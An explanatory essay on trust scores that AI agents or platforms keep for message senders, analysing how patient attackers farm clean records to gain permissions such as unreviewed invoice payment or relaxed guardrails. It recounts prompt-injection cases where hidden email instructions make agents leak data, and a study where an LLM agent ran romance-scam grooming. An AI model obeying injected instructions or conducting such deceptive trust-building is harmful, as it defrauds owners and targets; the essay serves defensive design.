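# Adaptive trust scores for the senders of AI agent inputs, and the patient attackers who exploit them

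## What is a trust score for the senders of messages to an AI agent?

A trust score is a number that an AI agent, or the platform running it, keeps for a sender and updates based on that sender's past behaviour. An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that uses outside tools to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A sender is any person, account, tool or other agent whose messages or outputs the agent reads. A sender's score rises if it causes no trouble, and in many designs a higher score lets it do more. Online auction sites scored sellers this way long before there were AI agents to protect, and their scores had the same weakness, which is that an attacker with enough time can also earn a good score.

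### The email agent

A hypothetical small company puts an AI agent in charge of its public email address. The agent can answer questions, share documents from the company's files and pay invoices. None of these abilities is unusual. The agent also keeps a trust score for each outside sender.

The agent has a public address, so it has to read text from strangers, including new customers and new accounts clerks at existing suppliers. As the email software vendor Nylas points out, messages arrive in an agent's workspace uninvited, so anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model.

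Some of those words may be a prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction from its owner. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar case. An email agent reads a stranger's email containing hidden instructions, then gathers sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The attack works only because the agent can read untrusted text, reach private data and send messages out. The company's agent can do all three and can also spend money.

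David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never go away entirely and that designers should limit the damage it can do. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database has separate channels for commands and data. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so an instruction from the owner and a sentence in a stranger's email reach it in the same form.

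One way to limit the damage is to have a person approve anything consequential. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it also warns that people tire of such prompts and click through them, which leaves only the appearance of oversight. An owner who must approve every reply to a long-standing supplier will soon stop reading what they approve, so it is natural to want fewer checks for familiar senders than for strangers. AgentContext's *Prompt Injection*, a reference page for developers, calls it a "pragmatic middle ground" to accept mail from known senders automatically and review the rest by hand. With a trust score, the software also determines which senders count as known.

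### Authentication, trust and authority

Suppose an agent receives an email from a regular supplier asking it to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The agent needs to establish who sent the email (authentication), how that sender has behaved before (trust) and what that sender may ask for (authority). A single score makes it easy to forget that these are separate questions.

Email has decent tools for authentication. DKIM lets an organisation sign its outgoing mail with a key linked to its domain name, the part of the address after the @ sign. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Service Overview* (Hansen, Crocker and Hallam-Baker, 2009), a valid signature neither raises nor lowers the trust a message deserves. The newer DMARC standard checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that the mail system has authenticated. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised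 its use, but not that the message is safe (Herr and Levine, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). DMARC doesn't deal with lookalike domains or misleading display names. It also authenticates domains, not people, so a thief writing from a stolen mailbox at the real supplier would normally pass. A trust score still needs authentication, because without a stable identifier the record might describe somebody else's conduct.

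Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of trust. Reliability trust is an estimate of how likely someone is to do what one depends on them to do. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on them in a particular situation. In his example, a sensible person refuses to climb down an old, fraying rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but climbs down it in a real fire. Their estimate of the rope is the same, but staying in the building has become more dangerous. A trust score measures reliability, at best, and leaves out what the company stands to lose. Jøsang adds that trust has a scope, so trusting someone to mind a child is no reason to let them repair the car. Similarly, a sender who has asked fifty sensible questions about delivery dates has a good record only on that kind of question.

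Authority is the right to have an action carried out, and it comes from the agent's owner. The companies that build the models have written down whose instructions should count. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks instructions from sources such as OpenAI, developers and users. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users as the model's "principals". A supplier who emails the company is none of these, even after a long correspondence. In the first version of its rules, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI already told models to treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information, not orders. The owner can tell the agent to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order. The supplier's email then triggers the payment, but the authority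 for it comes from the owner's rule.

Security jargon can blur the difference between trust and authorization. A tutorial by Jøsang (2009) sums up one common usage as "Trusted user = authorized user". In that usage, a user is called trusted because someone has decided to grant them access. With an adaptive score, a sender gains access through good behaviour, without anyone deciding to grant it.

### The basic score

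The simplest serious formula comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If a sender has had S good contacts and F bad ones, then

score = (S + 1) / (S + F + 2)

The score is based on the assumption that each sender has a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well on any given contact. Before the first contact, every value from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely. Each contact then shifts the odds towards the values that fit it better, by the ordinary rules of probability. The result is a beta distribution, and the score is its average. In effect, every sender starts with one imaginary good contact and one imaginary bad one.

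A stranger therefore scores 0.5. *Towards Trust and Reputation as a Service in a Blockchain-based Decentralized Marketplace* (2024) reaches the same figure by modeling a new seller as an urn of balls, with a black ball for each honest transaction. If every possible mix of balls is equally likely, the chance of drawing a black ball first is one half. A score of 0.5 means that nothing is known about the stranger's honesty, not that half of all strangers are dishonest.

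| Good contacts | Bad contacts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.98 |

With a clean record, reaching a score of t takes (2t − 1)/(1 − t) good contacts, which gives eight for 0.9 and 98 for 0.99. The last row of the table deserves a second look. One bad contact costs the newer sender eight hundredths and the old hand only one, so a long record cushions the very act that ought to worry the owner most. (Many designs add trust decay, which shrinks the weight of old evidence over time.)

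The formula is still in use. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, starts every agent from the same even prior and sorts agents into tiers by score and number of contacts. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also starts newcomers at 0.5, but when the stakes are high it uses the more cautious Wilson lower bound, which is roughly the lowest success rate that still fits the record at 95% confidence. For a clean record of n contacts, the bound is n/(n + 3.84). Eight clean contacts then give a score of 0.68 instead of 0.9. Reaching 0.9 takes 35 clean contacts, and reaching 0.99 takes 381. An attacker would need about four times as many clean contacts to reach these scores, but no new skill.

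### From score to permission

A score has no effect until somebody attaches consequences to it, such as thresholds, the scores at which a sender gains a further permission. The company's owner might let anyone ask questions, let senders at 0.9 or above receive documents, and have the agent pay invoices without human review for senders at 0.99 or above. Under the basic formula, a sender can receive documents after eight harmless emails and have invoices paid without review after 98.

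Asking for a longer record when more is at stake is an old idea. Jøsang describes a table that Manchala drew up in the 1990s, which set the cost of a transaction against the history of past dealings. The more expensive the transaction, the better the history had to be before a merchant could skip verification. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permission in language-model agents, similarly proposes that an agent act only if the risk of the action stays below the current level of trust. The risk is the largest of three quantities: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. By that measure a payment needs far more trust than an answer about opening hours, which seems right, but the agent would still make the payment if the level of trust were high enough.

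Thresholds can also take permissions away. *AGENTCAP* (2026) scores the agent itself, not the people who write to it. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each anomalous action. After two anomalous actions in a row, the agent can no longer make changes, and a third puts it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. Removing permissions by mistake is mostly an inconvenience, whereas a company can lose money when a rising score gives permissions to the wrong outsider.

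### Careless, opportunistic, strategic and patient senders

Some people send harmful content by accident. A careless sender might attach the wrong invoice or forward a document without noticing the hidden text in it. The basic score can measure this kind of behaviour because careless people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) stress, the underlying model assumes that each party's probability of success doesn't change over time.

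An opportunistic sender has no plan but takes advantage of an opportunity when one turns up, like a genuine customer who discovers that the agent will send out any price list on request. A strategic adversary knows or infers the scoring rule and chooses behaviour to exploit it. A patient adversary is a strategic one who is willing to behave well for a long time before attacking. The fixed probability does not describe these last two, because they behave perfectly for as long as it suits them, and their scores reflect that good behaviour.

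The basic attack has three steps: behave well, cross the threshold, make the harmful request. Against the email agent, the attacker registers a plausible domain, sets up DKIM properly and starts writing. The emails ask about delivery times, confirm a meeting, say thank you. At one each working day, 98 of them take about twenty weeks. Then comes an invoice for goods that nobody ordered, and the agent pays it. The invoice needs no hidden instructions, since by then the sender has permission to ask. The signature was valid and the arithmetic was correct. (One attacker can also run many such identities side by side.)

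People were doing this by hand 25 years ago. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The ratings were misleading, and the sale collapsed just before completion because the buyer became suspicious. Jøsang and Ismail conclude more generally that someone can cash in a good reputation through one fraudulent deal with a high gain.

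Marketplaces faced the problem first because they brought many strangers together with little to protect them. Jøsang and Ismail note that when distant strangers trade, it is often unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction, and a lawsuit can cost more than the goods. Ratings offered protection instead. Peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers swap files directly, had a similar need because any file might carry a virus and no shop was responsible for it. Jøsang calls such community ratings "soft security", in contrast to "hard" security, where the owner of a resource decides who may do what. The email agent has an owner who can decide this, which should make its problem easier.

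An agent is worse off than a buyer in one respect, because the content of a single message can harm it. A buyer who reads a dishonest listing can still walk away without losing anything. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. According to the vendor Sista AI, an attacker only had to send one normal-looking email with a hidden instruction, and the assistant would leak internal company data the next time someone asked it an unrelated question. The attacker needed no history of good behaviour, and a threshold for paying invoices would not have stopped the attack.

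David C passes on a rule for this danger, which is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the payment tool. But if the owner lets the trust score set those privileges, a patient sender who reaches 0.99 can do more than submit an invoice, because the agent will have access to the payment tool while it reads anything that sender writes, including hidden instructions.

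## How do agent systems turn past contact into permission?

The company's email agent is imaginary, but programmers have been writing rules like its thresholds for about 25 years. The oldest ones sort email. Newer ones govern how freely a chatbot answers dangerous questions, or how much money an AI agent may spend. The rules differ in what counts as evidence of trust and, more importantly, in what a good record permits.

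### Email's automatic whitelists

A whitelist is a list of senders whose mail gets past the spam filter. Keeping one by hand is tedious, so many mail products build one automatically from the addresses the user writes to. A commenter on *The Auto-WhiteList*, a wiki page about the free spam filter SpamAssassin, describes this as the usual meaning of "auto-whitelist".

SpamAssassin's own version, which dates from about 2001, is closer to a trust score. The filter gives each message points for suspicious features, and a message with enough points counts as spam. The auto-whitelist then moves the points towards the average of the sender's earlier mail. With the default setting, as SpamAssassin documents it, the formula is

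final points = points + (average − points) × 0.5

If a sender's earlier mail averaged 0, a message that would have scored 7 points gets 3.5. But if the sender's only earlier message scored 20, a message that would have scored only 2 gets 11. The filter identifies a sender by the "From" address and the first half of the IP address, so forging a familiar address is not enough to get its reputation.

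The formula ignores how many messages went into the average. If a sender's only earlier message scored −5 and the next scores +10, the formula adjusts the new message's score to 2.5. According to SpamAssassin, the result would be the same after 1,000 earlier messages averaging −5. An attacker could therefore get the full benefit of a good record by first sending a single harmless email.

In 2014 SpamAssassin introduced a replacement called TxRep, which includes the new message in the average before moving the message's points towards that average. Under that rule, ignoring the plugin's other adjustments, the sender with one earlier message now gets 6.25 points, while the sender with 1,000 still gets about 2.5. TxRep also multiplies the weight of old evidence by a forgetting factor, from 0 to 1, each time a new message arrives. The default is 0.98, so a message loses half its weight after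 about 34 later ones. A sender who goes silent for a year keeps the same reputation, because TxRep reduces the weight of old messages only when new ones arrive.

TxRep can also improve an address's total by 10 points whenever a local user writes to it, on the assumption that the user will want to see the reply. This makes sense when a person chooses whom to write to, but the company's agent answers anyone who asks about opening hours, so a stranger would earn another 10-point improvement with every question. Some automated whitelists have already admitted spammers because a user's mailbox had sent them an out-of-office reply.

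SpamAssassin's wiki page mentions gaming only once, in a remark about spammers who send a few harmless messages before the spam. It points administrators to a tool for deleting those senders' records, which helps only after the spam has arrived. The tactic only got spam into the inbox, which mattered less before AI agents were reading the mail.

### Guardrails that relax for trusted users

A guardrail is a filter around a language model that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Most guardrails apply the same rules to everyone, which frustrates people with a professional reason to ask sensitive questions, such as police officers researching a crime. *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) proposes a guardrail that gives each user a trust score from 0 to 1. It allows harmless questions from everyone and sensitive ones only from users whose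 score reaches a threshold.

Part of the score comes from the user's own history with the model:

direct trust = (a + w·c + 1) / (a + n·b + 2)

Here a and b are the numbers of safe and unsafe messages, with older messages counting for less, and n makes each unsafe message count for more. The quantity c measures how closely the latest message resembles the user's earlier ones, and w sets how much that resemblance matters. The formula reduces to the basic score of Jøsang and Ismail if you remove the resemblance term, the discount for older messages and the extra penalty for unsafe ones. Hu and colleagues include resemblance because they treat consistent behaviour as a sign of trustworthiness, but an attacker can also be consistent by asking the same routine question every day.

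The rest of the score comes from third parties that vouch for the user, as a university does by confirming someone's email address. A third party's rating counts for more if that party has high standing, and for less if the user's field has little to do with the question, as when a chemist asks about hacking.

The mix of the two parts depends on who is vouching. With a top-ranked voucher, direct trust has no weight. With a low-ranked one, or if direct trust is below a set minimum, only direct trust counts. In between, the guardrail blends them. The rule has awkward results at both ends:

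- If a user has a single top-ranked voucher, misconduct doesn't lower their score at all. Someone who steals such an account inherits a score that their own behaviour can't damage.
- If a user has only a low-ranked voucher, the score is simply their record with the model. Under the basic formula, three safe messages are enough for a score of 0.8, and 18 are enough for 0.95.

Those two scores matter because Hu and colleagues use them as thresholds in a demonstration with hazardous technical information. A score of 0.8 unlocks general material and 0.95 unlocks detailed instructions. They do provide for higher thresholds when the voucher is less reliable and the question more sensitive. Users must also verify their identity again after every ten high-risk interactions, whatever their score. (In tests with invented users, the guardrail mostly answered experts' sensitive questions in their own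 field and refused those outside it.)

Hu and colleagues argue that their design withstands a "wolf in sheep's clothing", an attacker who hides sensitive questions among harmless ones. In their simulation, each sensitive question lowers direct trust, and the harmless ones in between don't repair it. This is a good defense against attackers who start probing early, but the simulation doesn't include a patient attacker, who would ask nothing sensitive until their score had passed the threshold. Hu and colleagues also expect attackers to have short histories and therefore low scores, which is true only of those who don't take the time to build a longer history. Fresh identity checks would expose a false credential, but possibly only after the attacker had received ten dangerous answers.

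### Spending limits that rise with good behaviour

Two recent proposals score AI agents themselves. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards such as DKIM. Neither is a standard, and the IETF lists both as individual drafts with no consensus behind them. Every Internet-Draft carries a notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress".

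Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, proposes that a central "trust authority" keep a score from 0 to 100 for each agent that makes payments. The score starts as the average of five numbers, which cover verification of the agent's code, the share of its payments that went through without trouble, the consistency of its behaviour, its length of service and its freedom from anomalies. Each successful payment then adds half a point, up to a maximum of 30 points after 60 payments. An attempt to exceed the spending limit subtracts 2 points, an anomaly 5 and a failed identity check 10.

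The score determines how much the agent may spend. Most levels also require agents to stay for a minimum time before they can move up.

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Wait at the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | None |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days |

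The limit per payment rises tenfold at L2, tenfold again at L3, and fiftyfold at L4, which gives a patient attacker a strong incentive to wait until L4.

Sharif calls this attack "trust farming". The attacker makes many small, legitimate payments and then one large fraudulent one. The main defence is the waiting time, and the trust authority also flags any payment of more than five times the agent's average. Sharif concedes that a patient adversary could still reach L4 after "60+ days", though the waits in the table add up to 51 days. The flag is also a weak obstacle, because an agent with a score of 90 that triggers it once drops to 85 and stays at L4. Sharif requires immediate blocking only for "probing", meaning three or more payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of the limit.

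Sharif's remaining argument is that running a legitimate operation for so long may cost more than the fraud brings in. This is doubtful, because the draft sets no minimum size for the payments that earn the bonus, and an attacker with a profitable side business would bear no cost. Sharif estimates that a hijacked L4 agent could, in the worst case, cause $200,000 in losses before anyone is likely to notice. Mandatory "enhanced auditing" at L4 might reduce that, depending on what the auditors look at and how soon.

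Sharif also keeps the five component numbers from the public so attackers can't find the weakest one and work on it. But the agent's owner can see them, and in trust farming the owner is the attacker.

Inactive agents lose 10 points after 30 days, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90. Sharif writes that the 30-point penalty effectively drops an agent to L0, but an agent with a score of 90 would fall to 60, which is still L3. The penalty disappears as soon as the agent becomes active again, so an attacker could build up an agent's score, leave the agent idle for a year and restore the score with one small payment. The draft leaves open whether the 30-day wait for L4 would then start again.

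The same levels may spread beyond payments. Sharif (2026), in *ATTP*, a broader draft from June, applies them to agents' actions in general.

### A score kept apart from identity

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, more carefully separates who an agent is from how it has behaved. AGTP is a proposed protocol for AI agents that gives each agent a verification tier and a trust score from 0 to 1. Tier 1 agents have proved their identity cryptographically, Tier 2 agents only claim to belong to an organisation, and Tier 3 is for experiments. A new agent should start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60.

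Under these rules, a good record can't make up for an unproven identity. A Tier 2 agent with a score of 0.85 may do little more than query documents and knowledge bases unless it obtains an additional certificate. Only Tier 1 agents may make financial transactions. This blocks the simplest version of the patient attack, in which an unverified account gains permissions just by behaving well for long enough.

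Tier 1 verification doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to go through it. An agent can qualify by showing control of an internet domain, and the attacker who registered a plausible domain to write to the email agent does control that domain. An agent can also qualify through an entry in a public log, which requires no domain. Both routes also require a valid certificate for the agent's software package. Like DKIM, these checks don't show whether the owner is honest.

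Hood lets each issuer choose the formula for its scores. The approach is modelled on credit bureaus, and Hood invites companies such as Experian and Equifax to score agents with their own proprietary methods. Suggested inputs include the strength of the agent's identity, its compliance with policy and its behavioural history, where older agents with clean records score higher than new ones. Hood still lists the method for calculating the behavioural part as an open item.

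There are no set thresholds, so each party that receives a score applies its own policy. Hood mentions one common pattern, which is to accept every request from agents above a threshold and send the rest to a human reviewer. An owner who did this would remove human review for the agents that had worked hardest to look safe.

Hood specifies how recent a score should be, from within 24 hours for read-only queries to within 30 seconds for purchases. But the draft also lets issuers refresh the scores of agents that make purchases as seldom as every five minutes, so a score could be too old for a purchase most of the time. These limits prevent an agent from presenting an old score after its record has gone bad, but a patient adversary doesn't need an old score because its current one is excellent until the attack.

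In a short section on gaming, Hood recommends preventing "score inflation" by relying on observable evidence, giving no weight to what agents claim about themselves, and publishing the scoring method so that outsiders can audit it. These measures would catch invented credentials, but months of good behaviour also count as observable evidence, and a strategic adversary can learn from the published method which behaviour to produce.

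### Official guidance and products

Scores also appear in official security advice. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a "trust algorithm" that decides whether to grant access to a resource. Under this approach, nobody gains access merely by being inside an organisation's network. The algorithm uses the request itself, records about the person or program making it, the state of their device, the resource's requirements and intelligence about current threats.

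The algorithm can be criteria-based, where a request must meet every condition, or score-based, where a weighted total must exceed a threshold set for the requested resource. It can also evaluate each request alone or take recent history into account. NIST prefers using history where the infrastructure allows it.

NIST uses history differently from Sharif's draft. In NIST's example, someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and the system may send an alert if they suddenly open more than 100. Past behaviour serves as a baseline for spotting a stolen account or a rogue employee. NIST expects the organisation to assign privileges to each person individually, and none of its examples shows anyone earning new privileges through long good conduct. Still, people could earn privileges that way in a score-based system that includes history in its inputs, if the organisation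 set the weights carelessly.

Software companies have begun to build such scores into tools for running agents. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for networks of cooperating agents, scores them from 0 to 1,000. New agents start at 500, which allows only restricted communication with other agents. By default, they need 700 for full communication. Policy compliance and security each make up a quarter of the score, and the rest depends on output quality, resource efficiency and behaviour towards other agents. Agents may report their own scores, but Microsoft requires the network to use the score in its registry.

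No one knows how many deployed agents loosen their permissions with experience. Microsoft's specification and the Internet-Drafts by Sharif and Hood contain no figures on use. Sharif offers a working software package, but its availability doesn't show how many people use it. Even SpamAssassin, which has by far the longest history of these designs, leaves TxRep off by default.

| Design | Who has a score | What a higher score unlocks | Threshold |
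|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | Email senders | Delivery to the inbox | None for reputation, which shifts each message's spam points |
| Hu and colleagues | Users of a language model | Answers to sensitive questions | 0.8 and 0.95 out of 1 in the demonstration |
| Sharif | Agents that make payments | Payments of up to $50,000 each | 80 out of 100 for the top level |
| Hood | Agents using AGTP | Whatever the receiving party allows within the agent's tier | Set by the receiving party |
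| NIST, score-based version | People, programs and devices requesting access | Access to a particular resource | Set for each resource |
| Microsoft | Agents in a shared network | Full communication with other agents | 700 out of 1,000 |

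## How much does a harmless record reveal about a strategic sender?

Most of these designs reward a sender for a run of harmless contacts. Such a run is good evidence about a careless sender, whose chance of misbehaving stays about the same from one message to the next. But a strategic sender who knows the email agent's threshold for invoices will behave well for 98 messages and misbehave in the 99th. Requiring a longer run doesn't help, because the attacker chooses when to misbehave.

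### A spotless record and the odds of honesty

Both honest senders and patient attackers send polite emails, so the company has to work out how much those emails should change its trust in a sender. Suppose that 99 of every 100 new senders are honest and one is a patient attacker, so the odds that a new sender is honest are 99 to 1. Suppose also that 1% of an honest sender's messages contain something the agent counts as bad, such as a forwarded file with hidden text the sender didn't notice, while the attacker sends nothing bad before striking.

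Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of this record from an honest sender ÷ chance of this record from an attacker)

An honest sender gets through 100 messages without a slip with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, while the attacker always does. A clean record of that length lowers the odds that the sender is honest from 99:1 to about 36:1. Over the same 100 messages, the basic score rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If every attacker with this record then sends a false invoice for $5,000 and the agent pays it, the company should expect to lose about $134 for each sender it promotes, compared with $50 if it had paid strangers.

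This is no reason to become suspicious of tidy suppliers. The drop depends on how often honest senders slip, and if they slip only once in 1,000 messages, the odds fall to about 90 to 1. If they never slip, the odds stay at 99 to 1. But there is no slip rate at which the odds go up. Messages that an attacker can copy perfectly never count in a sender's favour, however many of them arrive. (An attacker who expected the owner to reason like this could also forward the occasional bad file, and the record would then carry no information either way.)

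A single score is misleading partly because it mixes honesty with ability. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models strategic senders in human-AI delegation, treats the two traits as separate. A patient attacker, who is able but dishonest, gets a higher basic score than an overworked accounts clerk who is honest but rather sloppy.

### When a clean record does help

Not all real attackers are patient. Suppose nine in ten are impatient, and each message from an impatient attacker has a 10% chance of being the attack. A clean record is then some evidence that the sender is not an attacker, because most impatient attackers reveal themselves early.

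| Clean messages | Basic score | Odds of honesty if every attacker is patient | Odds of honesty if nine in ten attackers are impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 90 to 1 | 216 to 1 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 66 to 1 | 585 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 36 to 1 | 362 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 13 to 1 | 133 to 1 |

In the right-hand column, the first 40 messages improve the odds almost sixfold. By then nearly all the remaining attackers are patient, and the odds start to worsen while the score keeps rising. The proportions are only illustrative, but they suggest that a short probation is worth having and that extending it soon stops helping.

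A clean record is also evidence of honesty if good behaviour costs attackers more than it costs honest senders. A genuine supplier makes money on every order it delivers, but a fraudster with no warehouse would have to buy the goods first. If only one attacker in 50 were willing to do that, a clean record of 100 deliveries would raise the odds of honesty from 99 to 1 to about 1,800 to 1. Both can send an email asking about delivery dates for almost nothing, so such emails don't help tell them apart.

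An attacker who passes up a chance to steal also gives up money. Once a sender has a trust score of 0.99 and could get a false invoice paid, each further month without a false invoice is some evidence of honesty, since an attacker who wanted $5,000 would probably have taken it. It is much weaker evidence against an attacker who is waiting to get a bigger invoice paid.

### The price of patience

The number of attackers who will wait depends largely on whether waiting is profitable. Let c be the attacker's cost per contact, n the number of contacts needed to cross the threshold, and V the prize. The discount factor δ measures patience as the value now of a dollar received one contact later. An attacker with a δ of 0.99 values a dollar at the next contact the same as 99 cents now.

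The first contact costs c now. In today's money the second costs δc, the third δ²c, and so on. The prize arrives after n contacts and is worth δ^n × V today. The attacker breaks even when

δ^n × V = c × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(n−1)) = c × (1 − δ^n) / (1 − δ)

The attack is worthwhile if the left side is larger. If the attacker doesn't mind waiting at all, δ is 1 and the condition becomes V > nc.

An attacker who doesn't mind waiting can send 98 messages at one cent each, spending 98 cents in total, to get a $5,000 invoice paid. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the expected prize is $5,000 × p, so one success in about 5,100 attempts covers the cost.

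The attack can be profitable even for an impatient attacker. At one message per working day, a δ of 0.99 means that money loses 1% of its value to the attacker every working day, which is a steep discount. The prize is still worth about $1,867 today, against a cost of 63 cents. The attack becomes unprofitable only when δ falls below about 0.895, meaning the attacker would give up more than a tenth of the money to have it one working day sooner.

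A stricter formula doesn't protect the company either. Under the Wilson lower bound, a score of 0.99 takes 381 clean contacts, which cost $3.81 and take about 76 weeks. With a δ of 0.99, the prize is worth $109 today, and the messages cost 98 cents in present value. Most of the drop from $1,867 comes from the longer wait and hardly any from the extra messages, so a minimum waiting period is a better deterrent than a higher message count, at least against impatient attackers. To deter a fully patient attacker through cost alone, the company would have to make each of the 98 contacts cost more than $51, and few customers would accept that. The owner can also limit what any sender can gain.

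The calculation leaves out fixed costs, such as registering a domain and studying the target. The attack would still be profitable if these came to several hundred dollars, provided it had a decent chance of success.

### Automated patience

The one-cent price is an assumption that depends on software writing the messages. Keeping up a friendly correspondence for months used to take a person's time. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studies romance-baiting scams, a criminal industry that relies on this labour. The scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

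The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the workforce found targets and built their trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, managed the workers and ran the technology.

To see whether a language model could do this work, Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day test on WhatsApp. They recruited 36 volunteers, of whom four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. Each volunteer believed they were getting to know two people and agreed to text each one for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' tactics. The other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. The agent split its replies into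 short bursts, added typos and delays, and went offline at night. Both partners followed agendas based on real scam playbooks.

At the end, the volunteers rated both partners on standard questionnaires about trust and connection. They trusted the language model more overall (p = 0.007, effect size r = 0.64), with the clearest differences in emotional trust and the sense of connection. They also rated the model as more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the model asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human partners asked.

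The size of that gap calls for some caution because the sample was small and came from university circles. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so the apps may explain some of the difference. The human partners were also beginners compared with people who do this all day under threat. And since the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the test couldn't show whether the model would have kept a stranger's interest. Still, an attacker only needs a system that befriends people adequately, and the one tested did so with models from 2024 and early 2025.

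The evidence that automation is cheap is weaker. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still cost less than paying for access to a model, and that this was the main obstacle to full automation. The researchers expect the obstacle to shrink as prices fall. An attack on the email agent would also need far less text than a romance scam, perhaps one polite question a day instead of long conversations.

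The targets in the test were people, so the results don't show how an AI agent would respond to the same treatment. The attacker's task looks easier against an agent with the basic score, though, because the score goes up with every message that causes no trouble, while a person had to like the partner before trusting them.

Screening the messages would probably not help much. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters over 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. One filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the others flagged 2% or less, and every flag was for an innocent remark. The friendly stage of the scam contained nothing the filters were built to find.

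### What reputation theory adds

Economists explained why bad actors imitate good ones long before anyone could automate the imitation. They started with a puzzle about a monopolist that has branches in many towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one town after another. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can give in and share the market, or fight a price war that hurts both sides. In the last town, the monopolist has no later competitors to scare off, so it gives in. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The monopolist could therefore never build a reputation for toughness, even though intuition suggests fighting early to scare off later competitors.

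Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the monopolist is a "strong" type that enjoys fighting. An ordinary, "weak" monopolist then has a reason to fight too, because surrendering once would prove that it is weak and invite every later competitor to enter the market.

In their model, a weak monopolist gets 0 if it gives in, loses 1 if it fights, and gets a, which is more than 1, if it has a town to itself. A competitor gets b, which is between 0 and 1, if the monopolist gives in, and loses 1 − b in a price war. With n towns left, competitors stay out if they think the chance that the monopolist is strong is greater than b^n. Because b^n shrinks fast as n grows, even a small chance can keep them out. If b is one half, a chance of one in a thousand is enough as long as more than ten towns remain.

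If honesty replaces toughness, the patient attacker is the weak type, which copies the strong one. Kreps and Wilson find that during the long stretch when both types would fight, seeing a fight shouldn't change anyone's belief about which type the monopolist is. The email example gives the same result when the slip rate is zero. The types behave differently only near the end. In one worked case, the competitors start out believing there is a one-in-ten chance that the monopolist is strong, and the weak type always fights until four towns are left, when it may give in.

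Kreps and Wilson also show that a weak monopolist surrenders at the first challenge if it is impatient enough to value the next town's profit at less than 1/(a + 1) of this town's, which is one third when a is 2. Its behaviour then reveals its type immediately, much as the first few emails expose an impatient attacker.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) is closer to the email agent's situation. One party has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by the other's actions. People become credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, or by doing useful things, and Sobel describes when it benefits them to "cash in" on that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), summarising the argument in *Reputation Pays*, write that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and that partnerships last until someone cashes in.

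The trusting party may even know that it faces an enemy. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who might have a secret source of information. A spy who has one leaves the information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target becomes less guarded.

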